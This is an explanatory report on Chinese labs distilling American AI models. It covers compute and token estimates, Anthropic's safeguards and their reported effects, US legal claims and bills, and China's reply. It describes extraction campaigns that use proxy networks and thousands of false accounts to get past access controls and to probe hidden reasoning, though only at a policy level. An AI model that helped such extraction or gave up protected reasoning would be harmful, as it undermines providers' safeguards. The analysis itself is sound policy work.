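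Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that OpenAI used about eleven times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Yet K2.5 scored 148.2, less than two points below GPT-5, which had come out almost six months earlier. Distillation could account for some of the difference in computing, since answers from a stronger model can replace part of the training needed to discover good solutions. More efficient designs and half a year of general progress could also account for some of it.

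Comparing how far open models lag in different skills might help to separate distillation from other explanations of their progress. Some American providers block many cybersecurity requests, so if distillation were driving the progress, open models should lag further behind in that field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag there, of six to seven months. But it also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, which providers have little reason to block. The longer cybersecurity lag is therefore weak evidence for distillation.

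### Exchanges compared with training sets

Lambert estimated how much text the campaigns in Anthropic's February report could have produced. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would have given Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion, and Lambert thought a tenfold increase would be very reasonable. The table also applies his assumption to some of the later campaigns and compares it with the 1,000 tokens per answer used in the earlier bandwidth calculation.

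| Campaign reported by Anthropic | Exchanges | Tokens, at 1,000 each | Tokens, at 10,000–25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5–3.75 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16.4 million | 16 billion | 164–410 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 12 billion | 121–303 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 billion | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

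Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. He wrote this before Anthropic reported a DeepSeek campaign 80 times as large, so his judgment may not apply to later models.

The token counts could be far too high for agents, because a program that runs an agent usually resends the whole conversation at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the exchanges contain 1.275 million tokens in total, an average of 25,500 each, but only 50,000 of those tokens are new.

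Even with the lower assumption, the larger campaigns could have supplied much or all of a dataset the size of Olmo 3's. It is less clear how much the data helped. Lambert notes that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, and that fitting them into a training pipeline is a research problem. But the s1 experiment showed that a small, well-chosen set of reasoning traces can help a lot.

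### The $5.6 million training run

People often cite DeepSeek's low training cost as evidence that Chinese companies can match American ones cheaply. The cost estimate comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, which multiplies the GPU hours used to train the model by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

| Stage of training | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
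| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total excludes the cost of staff, data preparation, and earlier research and experiments, so it is far below what the company spent to be able to build V3.

The NSA, CISA and FBI object that the figure also leaves out distilled data. Post-training, where such data would be most useful, accounts for only $10,000 of the total, and the computing would have cost the same no matter where the examples came from. We therefore can't tell from the figure whether DeepSeek used distilled data.

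However, buying the answers would have added little to the total. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, a dataset of 20 billion tokens would cost $200,000, less than 4% of the published figure. The larger omission would be the cost of developing the teacher model, which for GPT-4 was reportedly $78 million for training alone.

That is irrelevant to what DeepSeek paid for its own training run, but it is relevant to whether a company without access to American models could have built V3 for the same money, though only if V3 depended on those models. The agencies assume in their objection that it did, so they can't also use the low cost as evidence for their claim.

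### What happened when access tightened

If distillation is important, cutting it off should slow the companies that rely on it. On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic had made it harder to probe Claude's hidden reasoning repeatedly through proxy networks, and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic put the false positive rate below 0.1%.

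A count of reasoning tokens leaves out final answers, summaries and grades, which can also help to train a student model. It also misses tokens taken by distillers Anthropic doesn't recognise. If distillers took 100 billion tokens before the change and 20 billion afterwards, but Anthropic noticed only 5 billion of the 20, it would measure a fall of 95% when the true fall was 80%.

Even if the fall really was 99%, the remaining tokens could still be useful. One per cent of 100 billion tokens is 1 billion, which is enough for 100,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each but far too few for a dataset the size of Olmo 3's.

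There is some evidence that safeguards against distillation have delayed a rival model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from 26 November, says that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind schedule, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

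*Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*, Boursorama's French version of the same report, cites another unnamed source who said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development too. The source said Moonshot had begun to collect data from Google's and Meta's models as data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to get. If so, a fall in extraction from Claude overstates the fall in the total data Moonshot could obtain.

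A second American measure took effect at almost the same time, on 19 November. This Commerce Department rule requires licences for overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with advanced computing power above a threshold of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

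GLM-5.5 was already late a week after the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly have caused that delay. It may cause further delays, though, and Reuters' source said it could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Companies may also have started to change their plans before the licence deadline. The Information reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million contract for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

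Chips account for most of the expected delay at Moonshot. A person familiar with its operations said that the usual six months between major releases could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until about the middle of 2027. Moonshot released its last three major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next would normally be due in January 2027. Moonshot's delay was only a forecast, whereas Zhipu had already missed a planned date.

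This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much distillation matters, but it is a poor one. There is no control, because no comparable company kept its access, and a model with about three trillion weights can be delayed for many reasons. The explanation for GLM-5.5 comes from one unnamed person. That person had little obvious reason to invent it, since it implies that Zhipu relied on distillation, but outsiders can't check what the person knew or how much of the delay the safeguards caused.

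### Post-training and pretraining

Chan told VOA that measures against distillation would probably affect some Chinese companies sooner than limits on computing would, because such measures affect post-training for interim releases. A developer can make an interim model by improving the post-training of existing pretrained weights, so new training examples can account for much of the improvement. A flagship model usually needs a new pretraining run, which takes far more text and computing.

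Buying a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens from a teacher model at $10 per million tokens would cost $150 million, compared with $200,000 for the fine-tuning dataset. It would also take 15 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, about a hundred times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Most pretraining text therefore has to come from elsewhere.

Zhipu's releases don't fit this division neatly. Three days before Reuters reported the flagship's delay, the company released GLM-5.4, an interim model built on an existing one with 750 billion weights. The flagship needs post-training too, so a shortage of examples could delay it even if pretraining went well. GLM-5.4 might also have been better with more distilled data, but nobody outside Zhipu can tell.

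Lambert and Klein disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes distillation less useful. Lambert thinks distillation helps less now that the best models need large-scale reinforcement learning, because the student has to generate its own attempts and another model's answers can't replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing. Klein argues that a rival can use distillation to extract the skills the teacher acquired through reinforcement learning. The experiments with reasoning traces support Klein on the early stage of a student's training, but Lambert's point applies once the student needs to improve beyond what the traces taught it.

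Distillation can also make up for a shortage of chips. Lambert calls it "a shortcut to more compute", because customers can pay for answers as they need them instead of building a cluster to generate the data. Wildeford notes that distillers also use the teacher model to clean and score existing data, which would otherwise be expensive. Restrictions on chips therefore make bought answers more valuable, and losing access to both may hurt a company more than the combined effects of losing each alone.

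A shortage of good data may be another reason to distil. Xu (2026) visited most of China's leading AI companies and reports in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* that the country has no full-fledged industry selling expert-written training data. He argues that independent developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they lack the data that Alibaba or ByteDance can get from their other businesses. Anthropic's later claim that Alibaba ran by far the largest distillation campaign weakens that distinction.

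Xu expects the loss of distillation to be "a temporary setback", because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chipmaking equipment. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, is more worried about temporary advantages. It argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil, at a time when AI systems may be about to speed up AI research. If that happens, an advantage of a few months could matter much more than it does now.

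### Catching up and overtaking

Xu writes that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, though the people who build it can take it further. This is roughly right for a student that only imitates. Once it reproduces the teacher's outputs perfectly, the distillation loss is zero and the student has nothing left to learn from them. But developers can keep only the teacher's best answers, as described earlier, and combine several teachers. If one teacher scores 90 in coding and 70 in mathematics, and another scores 70 and 90, a student that scores 85 in both has a higher average than either teacher.

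Developers can then add their own reinforcement learning and better designs. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was at one time ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes much of this lead to good internal distillation from versions of Opus. For the same reason, he rejects the claim that Chinese models could never pass the American ones they learned from, although he thinks they are unlikely to.

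A company that depends on its teacher for a particular skill still has to wait for each new version. If it needs one month to collect answers and two to train and test its model, it will be at least three months behind the teacher's release on that skill. It will be further behind the teacher's developer, which had the model before the public did. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who trained Qwen on answers from OpenAI's o1 warned in their paper that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

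## What the law protects

Under American law, whether a company may train on answers from a rival's model depends mostly on how it got them. Suppose a start-up called Birch opens an account with a large AI provider in its own name and accepts terms of service that forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Birch stays within the usage limits, collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, and trains a competing model on them. At $10 per million tokens, it pays the provider $10,000.

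The provider could sue over copyright, trade secrets, breach of contract or unauthorised access to its computers. Tiwari, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, finds that each leaves gaps in the provider's protection.

### Copyright

The copyright claim fails because nobody owns a copyright in an answer that a model wrote by itself. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

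Some answers may contain protected text, such as a passage the model memorised from a novel. But that copyright belongs to the novelist or publisher, so it doesn't help the provider. The provider might own the copyright in fine-tuning examples that its staff wrote, and a model can reproduce some of them. The provider would then have to find those examples among Birch's million answers, and they would probably be a small part of what Birch learned.

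Even if the answers were protected, Birch could argue that training on them was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court accepted that argument for books Anthropic had obtained lawfully, though not for its permanent library of pirated copies. The court stressed that the resulting model could do things no single book could. Birch's argument would be weaker because its model does much the same job as the model it learned from.

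### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. To win a claim, the owner has to show that someone acquired, used or disclosed it improperly. A model's weights may well qualify, but Birch never obtains them, and the provider deliberately sends the model's answers to customers.

The most helpful precedent for the provider is *Compulife v. Newman*, a dispute between sellers of insurance quotes. Compulife let anyone look up quotes on its website. The defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million of them automatically, then used them to build a competing service. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that the database as a whole could be a trade secret even though each quote was public. The court reasoned that Compulife had implicitly allowed visitors to take as many quotes as a person could by hand,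 but that using a bot to take far more could be improper. In 2024 the court upheld a finding against the defendants and repeated that conduct can be improper even if no other law forbids it.

Birch looks similar to the Compulife defendants in scale, since someone who asked one question a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly six years to collect a million answers. But APIs are built for programs to send requests, and Birch has express permission to use this one, whereas visitors to Compulife's website had only implicit permission. Tiwari also points out that the defendants couldn't have collected the quotes without copying part of Compulife's copyrighted code.

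Another difference is that each quote came from Compulife's database, so someone with enough quotes had a large part of the database, whereas a model's answers aren't pieces of its weights. The provider could instead claim the model's overall behaviour as its secret, but customers see that behaviour every day. Birch could also argue that its work was reverse engineering, which federal trade secret law doesn't treat as improper.

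The provider would have a better claim over hidden reasoning traces, because it takes deliberate steps to keep them from customers. If Birch had tricked the model into revealing them, the provider could point to a secret and an improper way of getting it. It would still need to prove what Birch did with the traces. Huxiu's *“对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛”* (2026), a Chinese overview of the American debate, says companies will probably find it very hard to prove the connection between collected outputs and a rival model's abilities.

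### Contract

The provider's best claim is breach of contract, because Birch promised not to train a competing model on the answers and then trained one. The provider can also close the account immediately, without going to court.

Getting compensation is harder, because a court normally awards only what the breach cost the provider. Birch paid for the answers it used, so the provider would have to show how many customers it lost to Birch's model, and how many of them it would have kept if Birch had trained on something else. The provider could also ask the court to stop Birch from selling the model, but the court might refuse.

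If Birch never opens an account and instead buys the million answers from a data vendor, it has made no promise to the provider, though the vendor may have broken one. A contract generally binds only the parties to it, a rule lawyers call privity. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors in this way. The provider might still have a claim against Birch for inducing the vendor to break its contract, especially if Birch ordered the answers in advance.

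### Computer access and false accounts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and both prosecutors and victims can bring cases under it. It was not written for a customer like Birch, who has a valid, paid account, because using a service for a forbidden purpose is different from breaking into it. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where it ruled that a police officer who took money to search a database hadn't violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database.

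The answer changes if the provider refuses to serve Birch and Birch gains access through 5,000 accounts opened under invented names. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours action against distillation, considers violations likely when a campaign uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to defeat access controls. The provider's case would be even stronger if it had already banned Birch.

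The table summarises how the facts affect each claim against Birch.

| Claim | Paid account in its own name | 5,000 false accounts | Answers bought from a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the answers | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |
| Trade secrets | Weak, unless courts extend *Compulife* | Deception helps show improper means, but the provider still needs a secret | Also depends on what Birch knew about the vendor's methods |
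| Breach of contract | Strong | Strong, if the provider can link Birch to the accounts | Usually none, except for inducing the vendor's breach |
| Unauthorised access | Weak | Likely | Weak, unless Birch helped the vendor get in |

Reuters wrote that distillation "is not illegal", in the report that The Straits Times carried. This is a fair description of the training method, but not of every way to collect the data. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, has called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage", according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). That goes further than the analysis above supports, because even when false accounts are used, the clearest offence is getting into the service by deception, not taking property.

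If Birch were in China, American prosecutors would struggle to bring its staff to trial, and a provider that won a lawsuit would struggle to collect damages. This is one reason the US government has concentrated on sanctions and trade restrictions.

### The response in Washington

Newsday reported that the White House promised in its April memo, NSTM-4, to work with American companies to identify distillation campaigns, build defences and find ways to punish offenders. Such a memo directs the government's own work and doesn't make distillation a crime. The State Department also sent a cable warning other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

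Congress has considered two bills that would add penalties. One is the U.S. House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), dated 15 April. It would have the Secretary of State assess which foreign entities are extracting the capabilities of closed American models, and it would create a public list of attackers, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Companies on the list could face blocking sanctions, which freeze assets and prohibit most dealings with Americans. They could also be added to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

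The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act, S. 5252) followed on 5 August with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. It would put the Commerce Department in charge. PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act* notes that its list would also include providers of fraudulent accounts, so it could reach the resellers that distillers use.

Neither bill appears to have become law by the start of December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended H.R. 8283 on 22 April by 43 votes to 0. Huxiu says in its summary that the House passed the bill, but describes only the committee vote in the body of the article. Tiwari, writing after the September advisory, lists both bills as still in committee. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were circulating provisions from the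 BLADE Act for possible inclusion in the annual defence bill. If that fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress in January, because unfinished bills lapse.

A third bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. According to MeriTalk, NIST would have 180 days to begin this work but no deadline for finishing the standards. The bill contains no penalties for distillation. Two House members, one from each party, introduced it on 22 October, and it went to the House science committee, MeriTalk reported.

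Developers already coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, and H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act would give them a confidential way to share information with the Commerce Department. Sharing matters because a distiller that one provider bans can turn to another, but sharing alone can't stop anyone from buying answers through a vendor.

The government could use the Entity List without a new law. It needs reasonable cause to believe that a company's activities harm national security or foreign policy, which is easier to establish than a breach of contract in court. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back from listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with China. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that listings and sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale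 distillation that amounted to theft.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October. Commerce listed seven Southeast Asian companies on 23 November, but Lau and colleagues link those listings to the dispute over Nvidia chips.

Washington sanctioned five Chinese companies on 19 October for the theft of AI trade secrets, but that case was about an employee. Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the companies had links to Linwei Ding, whom a jury had convicted of stealing secrets from Google while he worked there. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes the sanctions as the first use of the 2022 Protecting American Intellectual Property Act against Chinese entities. To use that law against a distiller, the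 government would have to identify a trade secret that the distiller took, which is the weak point in the case against Birch.

The two main bills cover only foreign entities. Tiwari wants Congress to close this gap with a narrow law against systematic, large-scale extraction by any competitor, even through authorised access. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because an American company usually agrees to the provider's terms and has assets that a court can reach. It is widest for companies that buy a model's answers from someone else, and a law limited to authorised access might miss them too.

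### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique in its September statement, which Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reproduces at length. The ministry also accused some American AI companies of abusing their dominant market positions by putting overly broad geographic restrictions and other unfair terms in their user agreements. It said the security agencies were using state power to protect private commercial interests.

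The ministry had already accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" in July and threatened unspecified countermeasures, The Indian Express reported in *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. In October it objected to the sanctions in the Ding case and to an American order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

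The ministry made a more concrete proposal on 26 October, when, according to Steptoe, it published draft rules that would let it punish foreign entities for infringing Chinese trade secrets in ways that threaten national interests. It could ban them from investing in China or trading with it, and bar their staff from entering the country. The public could comment until 24 November. The draft responds to the trade secret sanctions rather than the distillation claims, but it suggests what countermeasures might look like.

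### Should the law restrict distillation?

Supporters of restrictions argue that developers will invest less if rivals can cheaply copy the results. Maldonado (2026) warns in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that foreign competitors benefit from American research without investing comparable amounts. Birch's $10,000 is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. But Birch also needs a capable base model, and the provider can sell its own model for months before a copy appears. Competition law and intellectual property law generally let companies learn from a rival's product, even one that was expensive to develop. How much protection developers need therefore depends on how much time distillation saves their rivals, which nobody has measured well.

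The security argument is that adversaries could use copied skills in weapons or cyberattacks without the original safeguards. Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, says that each month of delay gives the United States time to build the safeguards it needs. Even a temporary delay can be worthwhile. However, sanctions can't undo the release of weights already published, and a rival can develop dangerous skills without distilling another developer's model. Identity checks and blocks on particularly dangerous requests may do more for security than a general ban on training with model outputs.

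Opponents worry about competition. The 179 start-ups that asked the Trump administration in July not to cut off foreign models argued that doing so would "entrench incumbents" and make AI more expensive. This is a good argument against banning Chinese open models, but not for letting companies collect answers through false accounts. The government could fine or sanction a distiller and leave its published model available. Blocking sanctions might still deter American customers, because they would have to work out which dealings with the developer remained legal.

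The providers' terms raise a separate competition problem. If every leading provider forbids customers to build competing models, a small group of companies can use contracts to keep newcomers from learning from the best systems. The best counterargument is that newcomers can learn from other models, including open ones whose licences allow distillation. That argument weakens if open models fall far behind, or if a provider interprets "competing" broadly enough to cover ordinary software.

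A badly drafted law could also harm researchers. A laboratory that tests 100 settings of a model on 10,000 prompts makes a million requests, as many as Birch. Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but wants changes to protect legitimate research, and Tiwari would exempt research, interoperability testing and competitive benchmarking. Tiwari thinks volume, pattern and purpose together can identify the conduct to prohibit. Purpose is the most important of these and the hardest to observe, since the laboratory and Birch may send similar prompts and differ only in what they do with the answers.

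Finally, critics accuse the developers of hypocrisy for training on other people's writing and then objecting when rivals train on their models' outputs. The developers can reply that they object to deception and broken promises, and *Bartz* also depended partly on how Anthropic had obtained the books. That reply is a good answer to a distiller with 5,000 false accounts, but it is less convincing as an argument for a new law against buyers like Birch, who pay for every answer. An author whose book Anthropic bought couldn't stop it from training on the book, so developers would have to explain why they should have more control over text that no human wrote.
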